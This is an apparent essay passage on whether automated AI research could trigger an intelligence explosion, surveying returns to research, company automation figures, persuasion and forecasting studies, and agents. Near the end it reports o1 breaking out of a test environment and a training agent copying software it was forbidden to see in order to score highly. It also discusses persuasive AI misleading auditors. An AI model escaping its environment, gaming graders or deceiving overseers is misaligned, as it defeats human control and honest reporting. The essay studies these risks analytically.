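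*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest recent account of how AI that does AI research could cause a sudden leap. Its 22 authors include the academics Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They think AI is on track to do most AI research within a few years. They are unsure whether an intelligence explosion would follow, but consider it plausible enough to prepare for.

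### How the loop would work

Suppose a company has a model that does AI research as well as a human expert. The company runs many copies to look for better training methods, better data and more efficient code. It uses their discoveries to build the next model, which is more capable or needs less computing power to run. The company can then run a better model or more copies on the same chips, so the next discoveries come sooner.

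Chan and colleagues focus on software because a company can use an improved model almost immediately, while better hardware takes years of manufacturing and construction. Earlier technologies also had feedback loops, such as better chips running better chip-design tools, but people still did most of the design work. In AI research, AI would do a growing share of the work.

By one estimate, OpenAI's computers could do the work of about 20 million researchers if they ran expert-level models, give or take a factor of ten. Amodei's country of 50 million geniuses falls within that range. The estimate puts the computers' output at about ten trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. It divides that by 500,000, about the number of tokens that models used on one set of research tasks in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. It also assumes that an expert-level model would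 cost about as much to run as a current one. If the model needed ten times as many tokens, the company would have a tenth as many researchers, which is still far more than the thousands of people who do the work now.

Chan and colleagues identify four kinds of friction. First, good ideas get harder to find, and extra researchers duplicate each other's work. Second, experiments need computing power, and training needs data. Third, some tasks may be hard to automate. Fourth, some steps, such as long training runs, take time no matter how many researchers there are.

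### Returns to research effort

Whether a growing workforce can outpace harder problems depends on what economists call the returns to research effort, or r. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that when progress is steady, r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency and effort both triple every year, r is 1.

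In the supplementary analysis by Chan and colleagues, A is the quality of the software and E is the amount of research labour:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ measures how much extra labour speeds up research, β measures how much harder research gets as the software improves, and r is λ/β. Once AI does all the research, the authors assume that E grows in proportion to A, because software that is twice as good supports twice as much research labour on the same chips. Replacing E with a multiple of A gives

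growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

where c is a constant. When r is above 1, λ is larger than β, so the growth rate rises as the software improves. When r is exactly 1, growth continues at the same rate, and when r is below 1, it slows down.

The table shows this calculation for four values of r. It starts from the paper's estimate that software improvements alone currently double training efficiency every 4.5 months. Seven doublings make the software 128 times as good.

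| r | λ and β | Fifth doubling takes | All seven take | Growth rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.75 and 1 | 9 months | 56 months | 0.3 times today's |
| 1 | 1 and 1 | 4.5 months | 31.5 months | the same as today's |
| 1.39 (the paper's averages) | 1.40 and 1.01 | 1.5 months | 16 months | 6.6 times today's |
| 1.5 | 1.5 and 1 | 1.1 months | 14 months | 11 times today's |

Chan and colleagues claim that progress could become ten times faster within about 1.5 years of full automation. At that pace, a year's worth of today's progress would take about five weeks. Their arithmetic is right. With their averages, each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before, so the growth rate reaches ten times today's after about 8.5 doublings. Nine doublings take about 17 months. If r were 1.5, progress would reach the tenfold pace after about 14 months.

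The inputs are much less certain than the arithmetic. The values of r come from an earlier analysis of three areas of AI research, with central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so in two of the three areas the data are compatible with a loop that slows down. Computing power grew quickly during the period the data cover, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from bigger computers. The estimates also leave out most improvements made after a model's initial training, which could make them too low.

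The starting speed also matters. A doubling every 4.5 months means efficiency improves more than sixfold a year. Cunningham and colleagues use an older estimate of threefold a year, or a doubling every 7.6 months. With that figure and the same r, reaching a tenfold pace would take nearly two and a half years, which is still fast but gives people another year to notice what is happening.

Taken literally, the formula also predicts infinite progress about two months after the tenfold point. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this is impossible and that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits. Nobody knows how much improvement is possible before then.

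### Waiting for chips, data and training runs

The formula leaves out three of the four frictions. Limited computing power may be the most serious. A fixed stock of chips can support a lot of progress if researchers can learn what works from small experiments. But if experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs, the limited evidence suggests that software alone could not produce an explosion. More efficient algorithms wouldn't solve this problem, because they would reduce the computing power needed for experiments and training runs by the same proportion. Chan and colleagues say the existing data can't settle whether small experiments are enough.

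Some algorithms also help only on very large computers. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which better algorithms stop improving a model once they get ahead of the computing power used to train it. In that case, automated researchers might make a burst of discoveries and then have to wait for more chips.

Data could be a bottleneck in some fields but not others. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, models can learn from whether their own attempts succeed. AI research resembles programming in this respect, since an agent can change some code and see whether the next model trains faster. In biology, the feedback may be slower and more expensive.

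Tasks that are hard to automate limit how much AI can speed up AI research. Suppose training depends on two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's computing needs to zero, training would still use half as much computing power as before, so efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues call this sort of temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making an existing model run faster, and less with designing a new kind of model.

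The slow steps could limit the acceleration early. Large training runs can take three months or more, but with the paper's average values, the third doubling already takes less than three months. Later doublings would therefore have to come from something faster than training a new model from scratch. Developers can improve an existing model repeatedly or find ways to train with less computing power, but nobody knows how much progress that would allow.

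### How much AI research AI already does

Most of the evidence that the loop has started comes from the companies themselves. In September 2026 Anthropic introduced an index of how much of its research and development Claude does. Raj's *AI is now building AI* describes the index's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL4, Claude "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic put 26% of its work at that level in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at or above AL3, the level where AI does large parts of the work under close direction. No area it measured had reached AL5.

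IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains that Anthropic started with about 15,000 tasks drawn from July work records, Slack messages and other documents. Claude investigated how staff did the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated they were. The 26% figure is therefore self-reported and depends on ratings from the model Anthropic was measuring.

The index measures how people and AI share the work, not how fast the work goes. If the 26% took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would run only about 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the rest, or smaller, because someone has to check its work.

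Other company figures also suggest that AI is doing more of the work of AI research. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits at the start of 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also describes a test of whether models can reproduce published research from the original code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had more or less mastered the test fifteen months later. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said that the share of its research computing power used by internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI also says it wants to build an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision.

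Outsiders have found some of the companies' evidence weak. In early 2026, Anthropic judged that its model Opus 4.6 couldn't easily replace entry-level researchers. It based this judgment mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to the *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. Chan and colleagues write that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

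### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress would keep speeding up if a company stopped adding staff and chips. They call this "self-sustaining acceleration", and the intelligence explosion Chan and colleagues describe would require it. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark scores into one number. They assume r is 1, and they estimate from past models that each 1% improvement in algorithms raises the ECI by about 0.065 points. On those figures, a one-point ECI gain has to make research about 15% more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself.

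The highest available estimate of AI's actual contribution comes from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues compare that gain with Claude's rise of 16 ECI points between February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. If the gain was spread evenly, productivity rose about 9% with each point. To meet the threshold, the same rise in ECI would have had to make research about nine times as productive.

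They think the fourfold figure is probably much too high. People are poor judges of how much AI helps them, and an influential 2025 trial found that AI had slowed programmers down. Researchers spend money on experiments as well as salaries, so doubling an engineer's output doesn't double the research. But they expect the gain from each point to be rising, because recent models help researchers more than early ones, which were almost useless to them.

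The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues mention a 2026 estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year rather than threefold. That would raise r to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%, which the generous estimate would exceed. But they also suspect that research effort has been growing much faster than they assumed, because OpenAI's use of coding agents has grown so quickly. That would lower r and raise the threshold again. Their conclusion that the loop can't yet sustain itself is therefore only a reasonable best guess.

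The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks a self-sustaining loop is much further off. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, whereas the figures just described imply less than twice as strong. He still expects extremely rapid progress, and he admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he may be doing the same.

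Naam argued, among other things, that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating. Progress clearly accelerated in 2024, when the best ECI scores began rising almost twice as fast, but Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* links this to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Automated research can't explain much of the speedup, because AI was still writing only a few percent of Anthropic's code at the start of 2025.

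There may have been a second acceleration since. The forum post *Over eight months of progress in two* discusses Anthropic's estimates of how fast its models improve. Growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year if the trend changed with Opus 4.5, or from 15.7 to 67.4 if it changed with Opus 4.6. The gap between these estimates means the higher one depends heavily on one unusually good model, Claude Mythos Preview, which came out two months after Opus 4.6. Todd concluded in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (May 2026) that AI was making researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration.

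In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (November 2026), Noah Smith quotes a METR report based on Anthropic's internal data. METR was confident that an acceleration in AI progress in late 2025 did not come from faster growth in training compute, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Smith points out that the report relies on Anthropic's private measure of ability and on data outsiders can't see.

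If METR is right, Naam's claim that nothing had accelerated is out of date. But AI could cause most of an acceleration without being able to sustain it. Progress at a company that keeps adding chips and researchers could speed up because of AI, then slow down when the money runs out.

Even the size of the effect inside Anthropic is disputed. Anthropic estimated that its overall progress would double only if AI helped its staff roughly ten times more than it did at the time. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt called this very unlikely. He thought progress would double if staff could work about five times as fast. If the fourfold figure for employee productivity meant what it seems to mean, Anthropic would already be close to doubling its progress, which is a good reason to doubt the figure.

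### Older arguments against an explosion

François Chollet made a more fundamental objection in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He argued that intelligence isn't something a brain has by itself, because people solve problems using language, tools and knowledge that others have built up over centuries. He added that science as a whole already improves itself, yet it has needed exponentially more people and money to keep its progress roughly steady.

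The first part of Chollet's argument works best against a lone machine rewriting its own code. The automated staff that Chan and colleagues imagine would have the company's papers, software, computers and human colleagues. Chollet's point about science is harder to dismiss, but it is a claim about r. Science has needed ever more researchers, and in the loop the researchers' own discoveries would increase their number. Whether their number grew fast enough would depend on how quickly problems in AI software got harder, and we can't learn that from his general history of science.

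The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), argued that the intelligence explosion is an extraordinary claim that needs far stronger evidence than its proponents have given. He expected diminishing returns, bottlenecks and physical limits to stop growth from accelerating for long. He also pointed out that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear improvements in what computers can do.

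That is a strong argument against growth that continues indefinitely, but a weaker one against a short burst, because nine doublings at the paper's average values would make progress ten times faster, even if r then fell below 1. Linear improvements can also matter a lot. A chess program that gains the same number of rating points each year will eventually beat the world champion almost every time.

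In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) thinks companies could automate AI research completely without getting general superintelligence soon afterwards. Cunningham and colleagues consider something similar likely in the near term. Automated research could produce systems that are extraordinarily good at programming, mathematics and other easily checked work but improve slowly at messier jobs. Programmers would then see a leap, though most other people might notice only a somewhat better assistant.

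### The AI 2027 forecast

The best-known forecast of a leap is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. In its scenario, AI becomes better than the best human programmers in March 2027, then takes over AI research and is superintelligent by around the end of that year. The forecast depends on the loop described above.

In early 2026, the project graded its predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, events the scenario placed at the end of 2027 would happen around the middle of 2029. But the scenario's most important claim is about what happens after AI takes over the research, and an accurate forecast of 2025 benchmark scores wouldn't have shown that claim was right.

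Other forecasters thought a large acceleration was less likely. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR study from August 2025 in which the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms, would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predictions) gave 8%. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* reports that at a July 2025 workshop, some experts saw AI's role in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools, while others thought a dramatic acceleration was possible.

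### Results that would favour a leap or gradual improvement

The share of work Claude leads can't by itself show whether there would be a sudden leap. If that share rose from 26% to nearly 100% and Anthropic's models kept improving at their earlier rate of about 15 points a year, that would be strong evidence for gradual improvement, because it would mean the work people used to do had not been limiting progress. Experiments showing that new methods have to be tested at full scale would also favour gradual improvement, since companies can't add chips as quickly as they can copy AI researchers.

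If models improved faster and faster while a company's chips and human staff stayed the same, that would be strong evidence for a leap. Companies are unlikely to stop buying chips to test this, so a more practical test would be to randomly give research teams either a new model or the previous one and compare how much they achieved. If a one-point improvement in the ECI regularly made whole research projects more than 15% more productive, the loop could probably sustain itself, provided r is about 1.

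Only the companies can collect most of this evidence. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making them report it, to develop ways of slowing or constraining automated research, and to prepare emergency plans before any intelligence explosion begins.

Superintelligence could still arrive if the result were negative. Introducing Naam's essay, Smith wrote that the AI of 2040 would look "godlike" whether or not there was an explosion in 2027. Developers could use the result to judge whether they were likely to have years or only months to study the systems that came before superintelligence.

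## How far ability can exceed human level and what it would achieve

Automated AI research would matter much less if AI could improve only a little beyond human level, or if a far more capable system could do little with its extra ability. These are separate questions. Chess programs are vastly better than any human, but this has changed almost nothing outside chess, while a trader who predicts prices only slightly better than everyone else can become very rich.

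### Low, high and unknown ceilings

A careful child can draw with even a superintelligence at noughts and crosses, but chess leaves much more room to exceed human play. In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, measures that room by the handicap, in pawns, that programs can give human players. When a program first beat the world champion in 1997, a one-pawn handicap was enough to give humans the advantage again. Programs can now give away about 2.4 pawns, and Alexander thinks it is too soon to say that they have stopped improving.

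*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver and colleagues, 2017) reports ratings for several versions of DeepMind's Go program. The version that beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in history, was rated 3,739, and AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. Under the standard formula, a gap of 1,446 points means that the older program would win about one game in 4,000, so the program that beat Lee was still far below the highest level possible.

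Nobody knows how far ability in science or strategy can go, and human performance is a poor guide to the limit. *AI is not normal technology* gives the example of predicting protein shapes. People had plateaued at about 40% accuracy, which could easily have looked like a natural limit, before DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%.

We should expect history's greatest geniuses to be close in ability even if there is no limit on intelligence nearby. When readers of the AI Futures Project's reply debated whether the history of genius reveals such a limit, one pointed out that Aristotle, Euler and Einstein seem to be in roughly the same league, although the world's population grew from about 50 million to billions. If talent follows a bell curve, the most talented of 50 million people is about 5.5 standard deviations above average, and the most talented of 8 billion is about 6.3, so a population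 160 times larger produces a top genius who is only slightly better. This clustering comes from how talent is distributed among humans, and that distribution doesn't apply to machines.

### Two predictions and their conditions

Narayanan and Kapoor expect few real tasks to be like chess. They think chance limits how well anyone can do at many of them (a high "irreducible error"), and that people are already close to that limit. They name two such tasks, so critics can test their view.

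They predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams and especially when they have simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

These conditions rule out a lot of evidence. A system that beats untrained people, or one expert working alone, hasn't clearly refuted the forecasting prediction. Changing people's opinions about tax policy doesn't refute the persuasion prediction, because people usually give up nothing when they change an opinion. Narayanan and Kapoor also admitted that their predictions were not fully precise, because they weren't sure how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses, such as limited patience when persuading someone.

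### Persuasion

The best test so far is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), from Oxford University and the UK government's AI Security Institute. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and rated it again. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion, compared with a chat about something non-political, and how much further AI moved it.

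| Human persuaders | Number | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had a good opportunity to do well. Four were world champions. They chose the topics as a group, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for a top prize of £1,000. For a second experiment, 43 of them returned after spending about eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their old conversations. The AI led by 6.0 points in the first experiment and 4.1 in the second, but the debaters' own improvement was too small to rule out chance.

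The AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers made the AI write at roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The slowed AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37, and the number of claims predicted how persuasive each group was.

This finding counts partly against Narayanan and Kapoor, but it doesn't suggest incomprehensible powers of persuasion either. The AI's individual messages were about as persuasive as a top debater's, and it won because it was faster. That supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that skilled people argue nearly as well as today's AI. But they also wrote that human slowness is irrelevant in most areas, and in text conversations that slowness accounted for the AI's whole lead.

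The fourth experiment came closer to testing self-interest. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

None of this evidence meets the self-interest condition. People gave up nothing by changing their opinions, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed an earlier test in which people gave a £20 bonus to charity, because people often make such donations voluntarily. A donation of a few pence is even weaker evidence. The experiments also compared AI with individuals rather than teams, and the humans couldn't paste in prepared text.

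*AI is not normal technology* points to suicides linked to conversations with chatbots, and to a man who tried to kill Queen Elizabeth II after talking to one. Those acts were certainly against the people's interests, but it is hard to know how much the chatbots contributed, and there was no human persuader to compare them with. An experiment that met the condition would have to get people to do something they would regret, which few ethics boards would allow. Researchers could perhaps try to talk participants into bad bets with money they had earned, then repay them afterwards.

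The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared too.

Even a temporary effect could matter for safety, because an auditor may only have to approve a system once. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that controlling AI would be much easier if superhuman persuasion were not a real concern, and they rely on people to audit and monitor AI systems. An auditor who questions a system by text is in a similar position to the participants, who were almost completely unable to tell when a persuader was making inaccurate claims. The system would only need to make a wrong decision seem right, not persuade the auditor to act against self-interest.

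### Forecasting

On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, in a forecasting competition with hundreds of entrants. Other AI systems came second and fifth, and humans came third and fourth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

The Cup doesn't meet the conditions either. Entrants competed individually, so there was no human team, and many questions weren't geopolitical. Delo's *Umetna inteligenca zdaj prekaša najboljše človeške napovedovalce* mentions questions about the price of oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. With hundreds of entrants, luck also strongly affects who finishes first. A forecaster who works with Preseen, which builds these systems, wrote in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that such tournaments are more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head tests.

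The platform that runs the Cup also compares a team of professional forecasters with a team of the best bots, which is much closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind. *AI Forecasting in 2026* lists four of these quarterly contests from mid-2024 to mid-2025. The professionals scored higher in all four, though the margin in one could have been due to chance. They won again in the spring 2026 round described in *FutureEval Spring Results*, although two bots slightly outscored one of the professionals. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake its professionals by mid-2027.

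On another benchmark, AI has probably already matched the best human forecasters. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the accuracy of several systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. The institute did not claim that the systems were better. It had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions.

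Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that some systems may just copy prediction markets. Forecasts from one older model had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. Good Judgment sells human superforecasting, so it has an interest in the answer, but an independent check supports part of the complaint. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that, after allowing for the number of tests, none of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark reliably beat the market price they were given. The 527 included the superforecasters, so the check doesn't show that humans are better.

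Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has held so far, because bots have matched human forecasters but not "meaningfully" outperformed them. It may not hold for long. The prediction would be wrong if a team of bots clearly beat a team of professionals on geopolitical questions for several seasons.

#### Whether forecasting is a fair test

Daniel Reeves expects AI to become only slightly superhuman at forecasting but wildly superhuman at most other things. In *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, he compares most forecasting to predicting next month's weather. A 2010 study he co-wrote found that prediction markets were only slightly more accurate than a very simple statistical model at predicting football games, baseball games and film revenues. He thinks judging superintelligence by its forecasting is like concluding that it's no big deal because it can't beat people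 at Candy Land, a children's game of pure luck.

Alexander thinks there is about a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond the best human forecasters. He argues that sport is an unusually bad guide to the limits of forecasting, because leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep games uncertain. On a set of questions that were mostly about geopolitics, professional forecasters have already removed about three times as much uncertainty as sports results suggest is possible.

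He also tried to estimate what the ceiling would mean in practice. Suppose a market of skilled forecasters gives a 50% chance to an event that will in fact happen. By his three rough estimates, the best possible AI would give it a 54%, 56% or 62% chance. He calls this napkin maths, and he chose the comparisons behind it partly because they were available. On these estimates, a system could be far better than any human on a rating scale and still be very unsure about next year's events.

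### Mathematics

Chance doesn't affect whether a proof is valid, so irreducible error can't keep AI near human level in mathematics. Progress there has been much faster. In July 2025, the research group Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of its FrontierMath test, a set of research-level problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best system scored about 5% at launch. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the one remaining problem that no AI had solved.

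The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI replaced the original 50 Tier 4 problems with a corrected set of 43, as part of an update that fixed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. But these errors can't explain much of the improvement. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, a score of 5% overall would have meant less than 9% on the rest.

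A perfect score on Tier 4 shows that AI can solve problems whose answers the setters already know. Open problems are a better test of whether it can go further. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician, left more than a thousand, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom lists on a website. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten. Bloom replied that the model had found solutions in published papers he hadn't known about, so it had done a useful literature search rather than solved the problems itself.

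Later claims are stronger. *AI is not normal technology* cites OpenAI's 2026 announcement that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* on 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. The manuscripts include a result about the Riemann zeta function, which describes how prime numbers are distributed, and a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, one of the most famous open problems in geometry.

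Many of the manuscripts came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. A Lean proof is very strong evidence that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but it doesn't show that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended or that the result is interesting. A referee who needed two weeks to read each manuscript would take nearly 28 years to read all 722.

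If most of these results hold up, no human mathematician comes close to that output. The manuscripts alone don't show that AI has ideas people can't follow, since a person might have found any one of the results given enough time. The results also haven't changed much outside mathematics yet, though people often take decades to find a use for a mathematical result.

### Chaos, experiments and missing data

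The limits Amodei described, including chaos, slow experiments and missing data, apply to the second question, what superior ability can achieve. If chaos doubles the error in a forecast every day, a superintelligence that measured the starting conditions a thousand times more accurately would gain only about ten more days of useful forecasts, because ten doublings multiply the error by 1,024. Measurements a million times more accurate would add only about twenty days.

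When a superintelligence can't predict a system, it could sometimes change the system instead. A person can put a leaf where they want it without being able to forecast where it would land if dropped. Similarly, a government with excellent AI might make a riot less likely even if it couldn't predict one.

A lack of data is a different kind of limit on what greater ability can achieve. Suppose a new drug causes a fatal reaction in one patient in 10,000. A trial of 3,000 people has about a 74% chance of including no such patient, in which case nobody, however clever, can find the reaction in its results. With 30,000 people the chance falls to about 5%, but a larger trial takes more money and time.

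A better scientist might predict the reaction from the drug's chemistry, or know which patients to watch. How far prediction can replace experiments depends on what evidence already exists. AlphaFold predicted protein shapes that would have taken laboratories years to measure. It could do this because researchers had spent decades measuring other proteins and publishing the results. In fields without such data, someone would first have to collect it.

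Narayanan and Kapoor's point about obstacles outside the system therefore applies to the next drug trial, but a capable system could help build the laboratories and collect the data for later trials.

### How small advantages add up

Several modest advantages could still give a system a lot of power. Suppose two companies compete over a long series of equally important decisions, and better forecasts let one win each decision 54% of the time. That company has about a 79% chance of winning most of the first 101 decisions, and a more than 99% chance of winning most of the first 1,001.

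Alexander adds that each of these advantages would make the others more useful. A system that forecasts better would probably also be better at designing policies and noticing risks nobody had thought to ask about.

This argument is strong when there are many independent decisions and the loser can try again. It is much weaker for a war or an attempted takeover, where one failure could be final. It also assumes that the other side has no similar system. If both companies buy the same forecaster, the advantage disappears. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that to be the normal situation. They accept that chess is an exception, because a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the program.

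Adding more AI systems to a group doesn't automatically help either, and can make the group perform worse. In the Metaculus results, combining the best bots improved their forecasts at first, but performance declined once a team had more than about ten bots. The larger teams had to include weaker bots, so this isn't a test of Amodei's identical geniuses.

### Uneven ability

AI can be uneven even within a single skill, such as forecasting. Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer one question, but it can't always open web pages that any person can read. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI forecasters match or beat top humans on ordinary questions. About a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. The experts Alexander consulted thought AI was still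 behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, which matter most for choosing policies.

This makes it harder to picture superintelligence as a slightly better assistant. Someone who has watched a system fail to open a web page may not expect it to out-argue a world champion debater. If dangerous abilities improve first, the system could become dangerous while it still seems clumsy and familiar.

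Uneven ability is also a problem for the prediction that AI will be far beyond humans at everything. Suppose a project has ten steps, and an AI does nine of them perfectly but fails at the tenth half the time. Half its projects will fail until it gets better at the tenth step. By Bostrom's definition, such a system might not count as superintelligent for years.

But the AI wouldn't have to do the tenth step itself if it could persuade or pay a person to do it. A system with a few extreme strengths and willing human helpers could therefore do much of what people expect from a superintelligence before it met the strict definition.

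## Whether a far more capable system would remain a tool

The hypothetical question-answering service described earlier became far better than any specialist without ever acting on its own. Developers who could build such a service might still go on to build agents. Companies already train the models behind their chatbots to work as agents, and some researchers expect competition to lead developers to build superintelligence that way too. Others think people could get most of the benefits of superhuman ability from systems with no lasting goals. Field found roughly this division between experts who expected a controllable tool and those who expected an uncontrollable agent.

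### Answers and actions

Suppose a company asks a chatbot how to cut its storage costs, and the chatbot lists files to delete, mistakenly including the only backup of the customer records. An employee has a chance to notice the mistake before deleting the files, whereas an agent that makes the same mistake deletes the backup itself, and the employee finds out afterwards.

The main problem with a chatbot is whether people can tell good advice from bad. Developers of an agent also have to control what it can access and what it does when something blocks the obvious route to its goal. Having people approve every action would give them more chances to object, but it would also remove much of the reason for using an agent.

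A system that only produces text can still be dangerous if it chooses the text for its effects. The forum discussion *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”* gives the example of a medical system that has to get rid of a disease. It tells the patient that a horrible death is certain, and the patient kills himself, which gets rid of the disease. One participant replied that a tool would work out the answer separately from how to present it. Today's chatbots don't clearly meet that standard, because developers train them partly on which replies people prefer.

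### How training on long tasks produces agents

Turning a chatbot into an agent requires little extra software. The model still produces text, but a program runs the commands in that text, adds the results to the model's input, and prompts it to continue.

Getting the model to do this well takes more training. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times and a grader scores the results. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in its high-scoring attempts. On a short question, that is little more than giving the answer, but on a task with two hundred steps it also includes planning, recovering from mistakes and finding another approach when the first one fails.

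This fits MIRI's expectation that training on long projects will make AI more goal-directed. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of Soares and Yudkowsky's online supplement, gives an early example in which OpenAI's o1 broke out of its test environment to fix a faulty test.

Graders usually score results, so training can also strengthen successful cheating. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident describes a training task in which an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. The agent found a way to reach the original, copied it and got a high score, which made similar behaviour more likely.

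### METR's time horizons

The shift towards longer tasks shows up in a measure called the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task that an AI agent should complete with a given probability, where length means the time a human expert needs. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR runs each model about eight times on each task and fits a curve relating success to the logarithm of human time. The curve has the form

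chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the human time, h is the 50% time horizon and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of five hours and an 80% horizon of one hour. On the same curve, it would complete a 25-hour task 20% of the time.

In 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* estimated the 50% horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models in January with a new set of tasks. The horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A later correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, but it considers measurements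 above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

These figures don't show that a model can replace an employee for two working days, because a model fails half the time on tasks as long as its 50% horizon. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) also warns that the original tasks all involved software or research, while AI's abilities vary greatly between types of task. Time horizons also measure ability rather than motivation. A model with a long horizon can keep pursuing a goal somebody gave it, but it needn't have any goals that outlast the task.

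### Keeping superhuman ability in tool form

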